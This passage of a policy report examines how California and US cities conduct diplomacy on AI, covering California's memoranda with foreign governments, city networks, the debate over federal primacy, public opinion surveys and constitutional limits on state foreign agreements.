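# Subnational AI diplomacy: California and US cities in global AI governance

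## How US states and cities deal with foreign governments, and what they have done on AI

Subnational diplomacy, which scholars also call paradiplomacy, means the official dealings of states, provinces, regions and cities with foreign governments and international bodies. American governors and mayors have long used it to win trade and investment and maintain cultural ties and, over the past two decades, to work with foreign partners on climate change. Since 2023 a small group of authors, most of them at Carnegie California, a programme of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has argued that states and cities should also conduct diplomacy on artificial intelligence. California is their main case. Klaus and Polsky (2023) reported in *Subnational Practices in AI Policy* that 35 of the top 50 AI companies were in the state.

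A state can make an agreement with a foreign government, or it can pass a domestic law that foreign governments and companies take into account. Discussions often conflate the two. California has done both, but its AI safety laws are purely domestic, and its agreements with foreign governments contain very little on AI.

### The instruments and what they commit a government to

Nina Hachigian was the first US special representative for city and state diplomacy, a State Department post. In *Subnational Diplomacy*, a December 2024 interview with the American Foreign Service Association, she used "subnational diplomacy" to mean official ties between a state or city and a foreign city, region or national government. She described how the mayor of Hoboken, New Jersey, set up a partnership with the Netherlands after bad floods to learn from Dutch experience, and how the mayor of Phoenix travelled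 to Taiwan to close a deal for a semiconductor factory.

The U.S. Conference of Mayors (2024) and the Truman Center, a policy institute, logged more than 1,600 international engagements by 166 US cities. The last column of the table breaks these engagements down by share.

| Instrument | What it involves | What it commits a government to | Share of engagements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sister cities | A standing tie between two cities, often for cultural and student exchange | Goodwill and some staff time | 54% |
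| Missions abroad | A mayor or governor travels with officials and local firms | Travel costs | 15% |
| Foreign delegations | The city receives visiting officials or investors | Hosting | 11% |
| City networks | Cities join a body that works on a common problem | Membership, sometimes a pledge or regular reporting | 9% |
| Sector partnerships and memoranda | The parties write down what they intend to do together | Meetings and contact points, usually without legal duties | 7% |
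| Trade offices | Staff in a foreign city help exporters and look for investors | A budget at home | Not listed |
| Seats at summits | Mayors or governors bring proposals to a meeting of national leaders | Preparation and attendance, with no vote | Not listed |

These figures are incomplete. The Truman Center calls its map of the data a selective snapshot, since its staff took most entries from government websites, news outlets and social media, and cities do not publish every partnership or meeting. Staff could easily miss an unpublicized exchange between two city technology offices.

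Governors often use the memorandum of understanding (MOU), a written statement of intended cooperation. California's recent MOUs share much of their legal wording. The Governments of Denmark and California's *Memorandum of Understanding on the Establishment of a Framework for Strategic Cooperation* (2025) and the UK Government's *UK–California memorandum of understanding* (2026) both run for five years and create no enforceable rights or duties. They transfer no money, and each side pays its own costs. Either party can leave by written notice, and the parties promise only to try to respect the notice period (60 days for Denmark, 30 for the UK). Carrying out the MOUs mainly takes officials' time. Designated offices on each side draw up an action plan, and the Danish and Californian offices are to meet at least once a year to review theirs. The disclaimers of legal force also bear on whether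 constitutional law allows a state to sign such a document.

Cities now have a more formal role at international summits. The G20 and G7 have city forums, the Urban 20 and Urban 7, through which mayors coordinate recommendations to national governments (Jordan and Klaus, *Diplomacy in Crisis, Subnational Diplomacy Evolves*, 2025). According to Columbia Global Centers' *U.S. Mayors and the Rising International Engagement of Cities* (2026), the Urban 7 summit of June 2026 was the first since cities became an official G7 engagement group, and US mayors took part in its closing side event. Engagement groups advise the national leaders, who still decide what goes into the final statement.

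### How climate policy built the practice

Much of the way US states and cities now work with foreign governments grew out of climate policy. In 2015 the Obama administration endorsed a pledge by 117 US mayors to track climate risks and coordinate their responses, alongside the Paris Agreement. The same year California and the German state of Baden-Württemberg started the Under2 Coalition, in which states and regions promise to cut their emissions. The Climate Group's policy director, quoted in its *UK Energy Secretary Ed Miliband and California Governor Gavin Newsom* (2026), credits California with co-founding the largest global network of states and regions working on climate. When President Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, the governors of California, New York and Washington formed the U.S. Climate Alliance, whose members promised to pursue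 the agreement's goals in their own states.

Cities have also formed their own networks. C40, a climate network of nearly 100 large cities, has 14 American members, according to O'Neill's *City Power in Global Affairs* (2025), a report for the Institute for Global Affairs. She treats climate as the leading example of mature local diplomacy. That is surely partly because mayors could contribute directly, since cities buy buses, run ports and enforce building codes. Los Angeles has maintained green shipping corridor agreements with Shanghai and Guangzhou even as relations between Washington and Beijing soured. Mayors have no comparable control over how companies train advanced AI models, and most of cities' AI work has been limited to the systems they buy and use.

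The State Department created the Subnational Diplomacy Unit in October 2022 to support this work. Led by Hachigian, its small team reached more than 5,500 local leaders and staff. The team briefed governors before they met heads of state, supplied data on foreign investment, and advised local officials who were about to meet Chinese counterparts. According to O'Neill, it also covered cybersecurity and fentanyl supply chains. In January 2025 the unit held a symposium for officials from nine countries. *Will a second Trump presidency help or hinder relationships between local leaders?* (Pejic, 2025) describes the symposium as an attempt to build skills among allies. Critics had called the unit's work partisan, which Hachigian firmly denied. The Trump administration eliminated the unit later in 2025, and O'Neill argues that cities have been more isolated abroad since.

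California carried on regardless. By May 2026 it had formed 42 international partnerships under Governor Gavin Newsom, by the count of the Governor of California (2026), and several more followed in the autumn:

- **Spain, 22 September 2026.** Newsom signed an MOU in New York with Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez and his deputy. The Governor of California's *As Trump undermines America’s alliances and energy security* (2026) lists clean energy, battery storage, carbon markets and methane among its subjects.
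- **Portugal, November 2026.** The two governments concluded an MOU around the UN climate conference in Antalya, which the Trump administration did not attend, as the Governor of California's *As Trump abandons America’s allies, Governor Newsom rallies world leaders* (2026) is at pains to point out.
- **Poland, 13 November 2026.** The partner is Poland's climate ministry. According to the Governor of California's *Following United Nations summit, Governor Newsom brings California’s climate work to Poland* (2026), the agreement covers energy systems, emissions, adaptation and carbon removal.
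- **Mexico, 2 and 3 December 2026.** California's environment secretary signed one MOU with the national environment ministry and another with Mexico City. The Governor of California's *California deepens its climate cooperation with Mexico through two new partnerships* (2026) describes the Mexico City document as non-binding.

The governor's office does not list AI among the subjects of the Spanish, Polish and Mexican agreements. The treaty-like agreements the state signed during its most active period in 2026 were about climate.

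### Exchange of practice on AI

The oldest example is the Cities Coalition for Digital Rights, which Amsterdam, Barcelona and New York launched in 2018 to "promote and defend digital rights". By late 2023 it had 50 member cities. Its founders did not design it for AI, but its concerns with privacy, bias and transparency in algorithms also applied to AI. Klaus and Polsky report that many cities, including US technology hubs, look to it for guidance on AI policy. Between May and June 2024, representatives of Toronto and New York ran an online survey of how local governments use and govern AI, and the coalition's *AI Governance Maturity Survey Results* presents the findings. The coalition is a forum for advice and advocacy, and has no authority over companies or its members' city councils.

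In 2023 Carnegie California and the Barcelona Centre for International Affairs (CIDOB), a Spanish think tank, began a series of workshops on local AI policy. Senior officials attended from California, Utah and Catalonia, and from the cities of Los Angeles, Carlsbad, Long Beach, Seattle, Boston and Barcelona. Representatives of industry and civil society also took part, as did the US Conference of Mayors and Eurocities, the network of large European cities. The workshops' known product is a working guide by Klaus and Polsky, dated December 2023. Because think tanks convened the meetings, officials could talk freely and did not commit their governments to anything.

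Ian Klaus directs Carnegie California, so the guide is partly a host's account of his own event. Even so, its main finding was that states and cities had not carried a decade of growing diplomatic skill over to AI. Local officials were taking guidance from national and international frameworks but had no influence on them.

Officials mostly exchanged advice about running a city. Boston had written interim guidelines that encouraged staff to experiment with generative AI and made them answerable for the results, while the state of Maine had banned it from government work for at least six months. Helsinki keeps a public register of the AI systems it uses, with plain descriptions of the data behind each one. San José has a very similar register, but Klaus and Polsky do not trace it to Helsinki's. Such influence is generally hard to trace, because cities that adopt a good idea leave no record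 of where it came from. Cities had many examples to borrow from. CIDOB's own atlas of urban AI listed 165 initiatives in 63 cities in 2023, though few of those cities had an overall strategy.

In its AI strategy, Catalonia's regional government says it wants to build up a local AI industry and protect the Catalan language, and it hopes to form links with other regions such as Scotland and Québec. None of these regions is in the US, but the strategy suggests what kinds of governments might want to deal with California. Regions with their own languages, universities and industrial policies have reasons to look for partners below the national level.

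### AI in California's agreements with foreign governments

California signed a memorandum of understanding with Denmark in San Francisco on 22 August 2025. KQED's *California and Denmark Sign ‘Comprehensive’ Agreement on Climate and Tech* (2025) reported that, according to officials, it would focus largely on green energy, sustainability and artificial intelligence. The Danish foreign minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, called it the most comprehensive agreement his country had made with any American state. The Governor of California's *California and Denmark sign new partnership on climate, technology efforts* (2025) presented the state as a guide to the world in the responsible use of emerging technology.

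The text contains much less about AI than those statements suggest. The term occurs once, in the preamble, where the two governments declare new technologies "including artificial intelligence" a joint priority and recognise the need for a safe and trustworthy digital future. The working sections refer to "emerging technologies", digital and government technology policy, and cyber resilience, any of which could include AI. The most promising clause lists activities that the parties may pursue, including dialogues about regulations, governance models and collaborative approaches to technology governance. Denmark applies the European Union's AI Act and California has its own law on the most advanced models, so officials could use these dialogues to compare the two regimes, though they are not obliged to.

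Denmark had commercial reasons to sign as well. It opened an innovation centre in Silicon Valley in 2006 and began what it calls tech diplomacy in 2017, bringing diplomats from around the world to the valley every year. Its consulate there coordinates the MOU for Denmark, and the Governor's Office of Business and Economic Development, the state's investment and trade agency, coordinates it for California.

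California's agreement with the United Kingdom, which Newsom and the British energy secretary, Ed Miliband, signed in London on 16 February 2026, mentions AI twice. The first mention is in the preamble, next to fusion, and the second is under clean energy technology, where the parties list research and academic cooperation "including on artificial intelligence, quantum technology, and fusion". The agreement's coordinators, the British energy department and the California Environmental Protection Agency, are a better guide to its purpose. The UK's AI Security Institute, the national body that tests advanced models, is not involved.

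Also in February 2026, California signed an MOU with the Lviv region of Ukraine. The text published by the California Governor's Office of Business and Economic Development (2026) lists "Emerging and Digital Technologies" as one of seven areas of cooperation, along with healthcare and energy innovation. The same office coordinates this agreement too. Like much of the Danish agreement, it is economic promotion that leaves room for AI projects if they get funding.

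### Rule-making, and the meeting in San Francisco

No US state or city is publicly known to have agreed on binding AI rules with a foreign government. Cities have come closest to making rules together through their purchasing.

San José, the largest city in Silicon Valley, leads the Government AI Coalition (GovAI Coalition), an alliance of public agencies on procurement that had 100 government signatories by December 2023. A company that wants to sell an AI system to the city fills in a factsheet on the data it used to build the system and the conditions under which the system performs well, and city staff check the answers against their needs. For a large vendor, one city's request is a nuisance, but if a hundred agencies ask for the same factsheet, the vendor has good reason to prepare it once and give it to everyone. The coalition says it hopes the factsheet will become an industry standard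 this way. This leverage covers only products that governments buy, so it has little effect on how developers train or test their most advanced models. The coalition also involves no agreement with a foreign government, so any influence abroad would come through vendors who offer foreign customers the same disclosures.

Barcelona has gone further with its own purchasing. Its 2021 strategy set out a procurement protocol that bans certain high-risk uses of AI in city services, using risk categories taken from the European Union. Cities and regions had little influence on the EU's rules in turn, and Klaus and Polsky describe their role in making the AI Act as largely consultative.

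San Francisco hosted a meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024 but was not a member of the network, which consists of national bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. The meeting is sometimes cited as evidence that cities already have a place in AI diplomacy. Jordan and Klaus cite it, together with the 2023 talks between Presidents Biden and Xi at Woodside, as a mark of California's value in world affairs. They also write that cities historically mattered to foreign policy as places where national representatives gathered, and only later as makers of policy themselves. San Francisco played the older role in 2024. Hosting such a meeting may bring a city contacts and prestige, but it does not make the city a party to what is discussed or agreed there.

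### Where AI stands among cities' international priorities

The best evidence on what cities want from their foreign relations is the University of Melbourne's *Cities and International Engagement Survey*, which researchers have run every two years since 2018, with the Carnegie Endowment as a partner. *City Diplomacy in Response to Multiple Crises* (Pejic, Kling and colleagues, 2025) reports the latest round. Of the 49 cities that took part in 2024, 82% named climate change as a priority for their international work, 39% named economic development and trade, and 33% named migration, up from 6% in 2020. The rise in migration suggests that priorities can shift quickly when a problem begins to affect cities directly.

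AI is not among those three. Jordan and Klaus, drawing on the survey, mention it only as an example of the emerging technologies that have helped raise the standing of cities in world affairs, which they list alongside the pandemic, wars, migration and climate-resilient infrastructure. The survey's sample is small and worldwide, and its 2024 answers cannot show how city governments have approached AI since. Still, few cities probably had a serious foreign policy on AI in 2024.

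The survey results are more encouraging about the method. In *City Diplomacy in Times of Multiple Crises*, Epifanio, Leavesley and colleagues (2025) report that 73% of respondents chose city networks as the activity with the greatest effect on local policy, and 60% of cities told Pejic's team that they had adapted policies from elsewhere. These findings fit the AI work of the digital rights coalition and the Barcelona workshops. However, they are cities' judgments of their own efforts. Some 30% of cities do not measure the impact of their international work, and Epifanio and colleagues found little systematic evidence that cities deeply involved in networks get better results than others.

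American cities may lean even more towards commerce. In the Conference of Mayors count, 45% of engagements served economic development, 43% culture and education, and 14% climate. The comparison is imperfect because the mayors' count covers individual ties, many of them old sister-city links, while the other figures are cities' stated priorities. Staffing is a limit in either case. Worldwide, 84% of the surveyed cities had an office for international relations, with a median staff of ten. Among the US cities that answered the mayors' survey, 60% had someone who handled international affairs as part of the job, and fewer than 20% had a dedicated director or manager. For most of them, a foreign policy on AI would start as an extra task for someone who already handles trade missions and sister cities.

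## The case for state and city engagement on AI, and the case for leaving it to Washington

States and cities have included little about AI in their foreign agreements, and few have the staff to do more. The fullest case for getting involved anyway comes from Carnegie California. Critics mostly attack state AI laws and say less about state diplomacy, so the two sides often address different questions.

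### The argument from Carnegie California

No single text sets out the full argument. Its premises come mainly from Klaus and Polsky's 2023 working guide and Jordan and Klaus's December 2025 chapter.

Klaus and Polsky start from local governments' existing experience with AI, citing a Bloomberg Philanthropies survey in which 96% of mayors were interested in using AI to improve local government and 69% of cities were exploring or testing it. They say states and cities share four goals: efficient services that the public trusts, fair and transparent use of AI, influence over the companies that supply it, and AI jobs and investment. A government can pursue the first two mostly at home, but the last two give it more reason to look for partners elsewhere.

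The argument also rests on the guide's finding that local officials' diplomatic practices have "not translated to the AI policy space". Klaus and Polsky write that these officials may learn from the people who got others to listen to local governments on climate change. This is the closest the guide comes to recommending AI diplomacy.

This step needs more support than they give it. Local governments' lack of influence matters only if their involvement would improve the frameworks. The case for involving them is fairly clear on climate because, as Jordan and Klaus point out, emissions and floods call for different measures in different places. Cities may also have something to add on AI in traffic control or public services, where they can report what worked. It seems much less likely that a city would know something about training an advanced model that a national testing body would not.

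Klaus and Polsky accept much of this. They describe national governments as leading on catastrophic risk and national security, and think they will probably lead on election integrity too. They also note that most local efforts deal with governments' own use of AI and do not address the larger changes it may bring to society. The guide therefore supports diplomacy about public-sector use of AI but gives little support to state diplomacy on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems.

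Jordan and Klaus also argue that states and cities can be a "steady hand" while national policy swings. The Trump administration, for example, has imposed tariffs on allies, closed the US Agency for International Development and left the Paris Agreement for a second time. Jordan and Klaus draw their evidence mainly from trade and climate. San Diego's mayor led a trade mission to South Korea, and Fresno's mayor went to Tokyo to learn about high-speed rail and reviving a downtown. Some local officials have kept up quieter ties with China where the economic case was strong but the politics looked bad.

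The argument applies less well to AI because there are few AI relationships to keep steady. The chapter's main AI example is Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre programme that the Trump administration announced with technology companies. It began in Abilene, Texas, whose cooperation matters to the project, but the town is dealing with Washington and American companies, not with a foreign government. States also have their own political cycles. Governor Newsom's last term ends in January 2027, and his successor may care less about foreign partnerships.

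Jordan and Klaus say that city diplomacy cannot replace national diplomacy, and they quote an article by Jon Temin and Max Bouchet, who observe that governors and mayors cannot sign treaties. They also concede that city networks developed within an international order that national governments built and are now dismantling. Their clearest recommendation is that officials should involve residents early in setting priorities and choosing foreign partners, perhaps through organised public deliberation.

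Neither text advises states to negotiate AI rules with foreign governments. Much of what readers take for advocacy describes what officials already do. The Carnegie Endowment takes no institutional positions on public policy, so the recommendations are the authors' own.

Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues (2023) note in the background to their opinion survey, *2023 Carnegie California Global Affairs Survey*, that California signed a climate memorandum with China's main planning agency in 2013, two years before what they call the breakthrough climate agreement between Washington and Beijing. They imply that a state can take up an issue before national governments are ready to. The order of events fits this claim, but it does not establish that the state's memorandum helped bring about the national agreement.

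### The argument for federal primacy

*Risks of State-Led AI Governance in a Federal Policy Vacuum* (Kennedy, Okolo and Grillaert, 2025) makes the most direct case against relying on states. It names three risks. First, using California as its example, it argues that states will probably be less able to resist pressure from the AI industry, despite notable earlier successes. Second, without clear federal direction, states may struggle to put a "patchwork" of rules into practice. Third, it argues that giving states a prominent role weakens American leadership on AI abroad, as well as the country's AI security and diplomacy. The paper calls for a cohesive central policy and strong US partnerships overseas, which is different from calling for less regulation.

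Others favour federal control because they want less regulation. The R Street Institute's *Don't let the states derail America's AI revolution* (2025), an opinion piece from a free-market think tank, counted nearly 900 AI-related measures in under three months of 2025, most of them state bills. It urged Congress to preempt, or override, state and local rules that burden interstate commerce in AI, while leaving states some of their traditional subjects, such as education and law enforcement. It argued that the internet grew in the 1990s because Washington shielded it from state and local regulation, and it took that approach as its model. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, gave the argument some support when he warned that his own state's AI law would create a complex compliance regime and asked Congress for a national approach.

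There are also constitutional and security arguments for leaving AI policy to Washington. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer told Congress that the Constitution gives it the lead role in protecting commerce between the states. The American Mind's *We Shouldn’t Let Blue States Dictate Our AI Policy* predicts that fifty clashing sets of rules will cripple national security.

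Congress has so far declined to act on these arguments. In 2025, supporters of a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws attached it to a large budget bill. They said it would prevent legal fragmentation and give Congress time to write a national framework, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. In March 2026 the White House tried again with a legislative framework, arguing that a patchwork of state rules would slow American companies and give China an advantage. States largely ignored it, Quartz reported. Newsom ordered AI companies with state contracts to follow safety and privacy standards.

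People who agree that Washington should lead disagree about which branch should do so. The Regulatory Review's *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls for Congress to pass detailed legislation and oversee how agencies carry it out, instead of deferring to the executive. The R Street Institute's *Congress Has Fresh Chance to Address AI Governance* also favors Congress over the White House, and suggests that a federal law could cover model safety and transparency. Foreign governments could plan around a statute with more confidence than around an executive order, which the next president can withdraw.

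Nearly all of this concerns laws that states pass at home. Even if Congress preempted every state AI law, Boston could still exchange information with Barcelona. Of the three risks that Kennedy et al. name, only the damage to American leadership abroad is directly relevant to subnational diplomacy.

### How the objections fare

In *Do We Need a ‘NIST for the States’?*, Lenhart (2025), a former White House and congressional technology adviser, gives a practical reason to worry about industry pressure: AI companies have vast legal teams, while a state attorney general may have a handful of lawyers for the whole field.

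The usual reply is that Washington gives in to lobbying too. While the administration was citing Chinese competition as a reason to override state laws, industry lobbyists got Congress to drop a clause that would have made the chipmaker Nvidia put American customers ahead of foreign sales, according to the BusinessWorld column *Big Tech always gets its way with this White House* (2025). The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went from calling regulation "essential" before Congress to lobbying against a minor safety provision within fifteen months. These examples make it hard to argue that Washington is safe from lobbying, though they do not show that states resist it any better.

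The patchwork objection has lost force since early 2025, at least for frontier models. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus?* (2026) found that only 12 states had passed rules specifically for AI developers or organisations that deploy AI, whereas critics sometimes cite 1,200 laws. The institute still sees a place for narrow federal preemption. Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026) reported that state frontier laws had begun to resemble each other by May 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both backed an Illinois bill similar to the laws of California and New York. OpenAI's Chris Lehane uses the term "reverse federalism" for states leading by passing similar laws. The objection remains stronger for laws like Colorado's, which apply to many ordinary businesses that use AI.

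*Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares state bills with foreign rules and companies' own frameworks up to June 2026. It finds that the strictest state proposals failed, and that the ones that became law were more modest and mirrored what the industry already did. This weakens the objection that states will create a patchwork of fifty conflicting regimes, and CSIS suggests that the laws could serve as a blueprint for Congress. But it is also roughly what one would expect if companies had strongly influenced the outcome, so it makes the worry about industry pressure more serious.

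Critics reasonably worry that a foreign ministry hearing one position from Washington and another from Sacramento may not know which will last, and may use one against the other. The best reply is that Washington's own position has been hard to rely on. CSIS's *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership*, published the day after President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, criticised him for going after them well before a durable federal framework existed. In June 2026, experts told Axios for *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* that an erratic export control strategy, with improvised decisions about access to advanced models, was undercutting the government's effort to sell American AI abroad. They also said the government was paying too little attention to China's spread of open-source models.

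Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* compares the embargo with the PRISM surveillance scandal of 2013. When President Obama assured Americans that the programme did not apply to them, people in other countries concluded that it applied to everyone else and began looking for alternatives to American technology.

Still, a federal mistake does not give states a role. California can discuss AI governance with Danish officials, but it cannot promise Denmark access to an advanced model or chip, because export controls are federal. If foreign governments mainly want a reliable supply of models and chips, a state has little to offer them.

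### Authority, influence and capacity

These objections stem from disagreements between the two sides about what states may lawfully do, how much influence they have, whether they are equipped for diplomacy, and whether their residents want it.

On legal authority, Thierer cites Congress's constitutional power over interstate commerce, while Tech Policy Press' *States Are the Stewards of the People’s Trust in AI* cites the states' broad powers over public health and safety, education, insurance and professional licensing. Both are right about the powers they cite. Even if Congress takes over regulation of frontier models, a state therefore still has plenty of AI questions within its own remit to discuss with a foreign counterpart, such as the use of AI in hospitals or schools. Whether it may turn such discussions into a formal agreement is a separate legal question.

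Lenhart makes the strongest argument on influence, though she would prefer national standards and sees the states' lack of foreign policy infrastructure as an underrated problem. Federal negotiators have usually brought values and voluntary frameworks to international talks, while states can bring laws. Foreign officials have a practical reason to care about those laws, because companies need the rules of different places to be compatible. This is a better reason to listen to California than the size of its economy alone. It also means that states' influence rests on their domestic legislation, and diplomacy is a way of using that influence.

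To remedy weak capacity, Lenhart proposes an association of states modelled on the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that helps develop technical standards. The association would represent states in international standards bodies, carry out shared research and publish common frameworks. It could also reduce conflicts between state laws. Her proposal is more concrete than any other in this debate, including those in the Carnegie texts, but she leaves open who would fund and run the association and which international bodies it should join.

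Federal capacity was shrinking when she wrote in May 2025, and states have not made up for the loss. The State Department had just eliminated its science and technology adviser's office as a standalone unit, and cuts to research grants threatened the outside partnerships that NIST's international work depends on.

Security is the weakest point in the states' case on capacity. In a report for the Institute for Global Affairs, O'Neill warns that a foreign business delegation at city hall may look harmless and still pose a national security threat. Bay Area mayors have particular reason for care because leading AI companies are nearby. The risk has grown because the State Department unit that used to advise local officials before such meetings no longer exists. Critics can take this as a reason for mayors to stay out of AI diplomacy, but it is at least as good a reason to restore the unit.

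### What Californians want

A government that deals with foreign leaders for its residents should have some idea whether they approve. Carnegie California has surveyed Californians on this every year since 2023. For the first survey, YouGov interviewed 1,542 adults in English and Spanish between 20 July and 15 August 2023 and matched them down to a final sample of 1,500, with a margin of error of 3.4 percentage points. The 2024 survey had 1,499 respondents. The table paraphrases the questions.

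| Year | Question | Yes | No or don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Should states and cities have an active role in addressing global challenges? | 50% | 50% |
| 2023 | Should state officials have a role in the international affairs of the United States? | 38% | 62% |
| 2023 | Should local and city officials have such a role? | 26% | 75% (rounded) |
| 2024 | Should California officials pursue global engagement with leaders from other nations? | 34% | 66% |
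| 2025 | The same question | 42% | 58% |

In 2023, support fell by 12 points when the question's wording changed from "global challenges" to the international affairs of the United States, and by another 12 when it changed from state to local officials. Respondents may have taken "addressing global challenges" to include cutting emissions or preparing for a pandemic at home, neither of which requires diplomacy.

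Jordan and Klaus report that about two-thirds of Californians answered "no" or "don't know" on engagement with foreign leaders in both 2023 and 2024. The figure is fair but easy to misread as opposition, because it includes people who did not know. On state officials in 2023, 33% said no and 29% did not know, so slightly more people were in favour than against. More people (46%) opposed engagement by local officials, but only 11% thought the federal government should discourage local officials' international work.

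Support has since risen eight points in a year, to 42% in 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). That is more than sampling error would normally produce in surveys of about 1,500 people, though most respondents still did not say yes.

None of these questions was about AI diplomacy. The closest, in 2023, was about an international agreement on AI standards, which 47% of respondents favoured and 20% opposed, with 34% unsure. Support was 63% among Democrats and 37% among Republicans. The answers do not show who respondents thought should negotiate such an agreement. Asked which government was doing the most about AI, 61% chose the federal government and 27% chose the state. For each level of government, about four in ten said it was doing too little. These answers predate California's frontier AI law and Trump's return to office, so they are a poor guide to which government Californians would trust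 with AI now.

Klaus and colleagues also asked Californians about the influence their state's laws have elsewhere, often called the California effect. Some 48% were at least somewhat comfortable with this influence in other parts of the United States, and 40% with it abroad. They were about as comfortable with their laws influencing foreign rules as with their state officials taking part in foreign affairs.

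Public support for international engagement is firmer on climate than on AI. Among Californians who supported engagement with foreign leaders in the 2024 survey, 47% favoured it on climate, 21% on trade and 10% on cultural exchange, which leaves only a small share for AI. Part of the problem is that residents often do not know about this work. Cities reported this in the 2024 survey of cities worldwide, even though 77% said they actively told residents about their international activities. Evidence from the rest of the country is limited. Musgrave (2025) writes in *The US Public’s Views of Paradiplomacy, 1988–2024* that little is known about public opinion on such activities, and the poll he set out to update was 36 years old.

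Public opinion on AI gives governors another reason for caution. *Carnegie California AI Survey*, a separate survey by Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues (2025), found that Californians expect AI to significantly affect their work, communities and democracy, but are anxious and uncertain about what the effects will be. Residents of the state's big cities usually agree on climate, migration and even foreign policy, but on AI the San Francisco Bay Area differs notably from the rest of California (Klaus and Baldassare, 2025). A governor who negotiates abroad on climate can probably count on a more united public than one who negotiates on AI.

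## What the Constitution and Washington allow a state to do abroad

The US Constitution limits states' foreign dealings, even when a governor has public support. Two clauses of Article I, section 10 restrict the agreements a state can make. Courts can also strike down a state law that interferes with federal foreign policy, whether or not the state has signed an agreement.

### Treaties and compacts

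Under the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution, a state could make a treaty with a foreign power if Congress approved. The Framers replaced this with an absolute ban, according to the Heritage Foundation's guide to the Constitution. The Treaty Clause forbids a state to enter into any "Treaty, Alliance, or Confederation", and Congress cannot waive the ban. The Compact Clause, however, lets a state enter into an "Agreement or Compact" with another state or a foreign power if Congress consents.

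The Constitution doesn't define "treaty" or "agreement", so judges have had to distinguish them. In *Holmes v. Jennison* (1840), Vermont's governor had ordered a sheriff to hand a murder suspect over to the Canadian authorities. Chief Justice Roger Taney, writing for a plurality of the Supreme Court, described a treaty as a formal instrument of the kind nations make with each other. But he read "agreement" broadly enough to include informal understandings, which would mean that many of today's memorandums of understanding (MOUs) need Congress's consent.

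In *Virginia v. Tennessee* (1893), a boundary dispute, the Court later narrowed the consent rule to agreements that increase the states' political power in a way that may interfere with federal supremacy. The justices observed that Massachusetts should not need Congress's permission to send its exhibits to the Chicago World's Fair along New York's Erie Canal.

*U.S. Steel v. Multistate Tax Commission* (1978) made the test for when an agreement between states needs Congress's consent more practical. Companies had challenged a commission that a group of states set up, without that consent, to audit large businesses and propose common tax rules. The Court upheld it because the agreement gave the states no power they would otherwise lack, they had not handed sovereign power to the commission, and each could leave at any time.

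Lawyers generally agree that the Compact Clause does not cover non-binding MOUs, for the same reasons. California's MOUs with Denmark and the UK bind neither side, and they give the state no new power, since its officials could hold the same meetings without one.

However, both of those Supreme Court cases concerned agreements between American states. The Court has never expressly applied the test to an agreement with a foreign government, as the Eastern District of California's *The United States of America v. The State of California* (2020) acknowledges. Lower courts have applied it, upholding a drainage agreement between North Dakota and Manitoba in 1917 and a programme for returning minors to Mexico in 1989. In 2001 the State Department's legal adviser thought the Supreme Court would probably apply the test to such agreements.

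Some scholars favor stricter limits on states' foreign agreements. The Heritage Foundation's *Compact Clause* argues that the Framers saw any foreign-affairs activity by states as so dangerous to the union that it should always require Congress's consent. Michael Glennon and Robert Sloane, whose 2016 book calls national exclusivity in foreign affairs a myth, count more than 400 agreements between states and Canadian provinces. A court that adopted the strict view would put many of these agreements in doubt, since long practice does not prove that they are lawful.

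### When foreign policy displaces state law

Courts can also strike down a state's own laws under a form of preemption specific to foreign affairs. Three Supreme Court cases define most of this doctrine.

*Zschernig v. Miller* (1968) concerned an Oregon law that stopped people abroad from inheriting property in the state unless their country gave Americans the same right and let heirs receive the money without confiscation. The heirs in the case lived in East Germany. The federal government told the Court that the law did not unduly interfere with foreign relations, but the Court ruled against Oregon because probate judges were using the law to pass judgement on communist governments. Judges call this field preemption, meaning that a state can lose even if its law doesn't contradict any particular federal policy.

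*Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000) concerned a Massachusetts law that barred state agencies from buying goods or services from anyone doing business with Burma. Three months after the restrictions took effect, Congress passed its own sanctions and gave the president discretion to adjust them. The Supreme Court struck down the state law because it reduced the economic leverage that Congress had given the president. There was concrete evidence of harm, since allies had protested and Japan and the European Union had filed complaints at the World Trade Organization.

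In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down, by five votes to four, a California law that required insurers doing business in the state to disclose policies sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945. The law was meant to help Holocaust survivors and their heirs pursue unpaid claims. President Clinton had agreed with Germany to handle such claims through a voluntary fund and an international commission. No treaty or statute prohibited California's law, but the majority found that it conflicted with the president's policy. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, noted that the Court had not relied on *Zschernig* since deciding it and did not want to revive it.

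The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, still applies field preemption. A challenger there must show both that the state law has no serious claim to address a traditional state responsibility and that it intrudes on the federal foreign affairs power.

The Constitution gives Congress control over foreign commerce, so states also may not place certain burdens on it. In *Japan Line v. County of Los Angeles* (1979), the Supreme Court struck down a local property tax on Japanese shipping containers because Japan already taxed them and the United States needed a uniform policy on foreign trade. But in *Barclays Bank v. Franchise Tax Board* (1994), it upheld California's method of taxing multinational companies despite foreign governments' protests, partly because Congress had chosen not to forbid it. Under these cases, a state testing fee charged only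 to foreign AI developers would be vulnerable, while a rule covering every developer above a certain size would be much more likely to survive a challenge.

### The carbon market with Québec

The closest precedent for a state agreement on AI is a lawsuit about California's carbon permit agreement with Québec. Each government runs a cap-and-trade programme, which limits total emissions and requires companies to hold a permit for each tonne they emit. They linked their programmes in 2013, and from January 2014 companies in one could use permits issued by the other. Over six years, 21 joint auctions raised about $12 billion for California. Ontario joined under a new agreement in 2017, then left the following year without giving notice.

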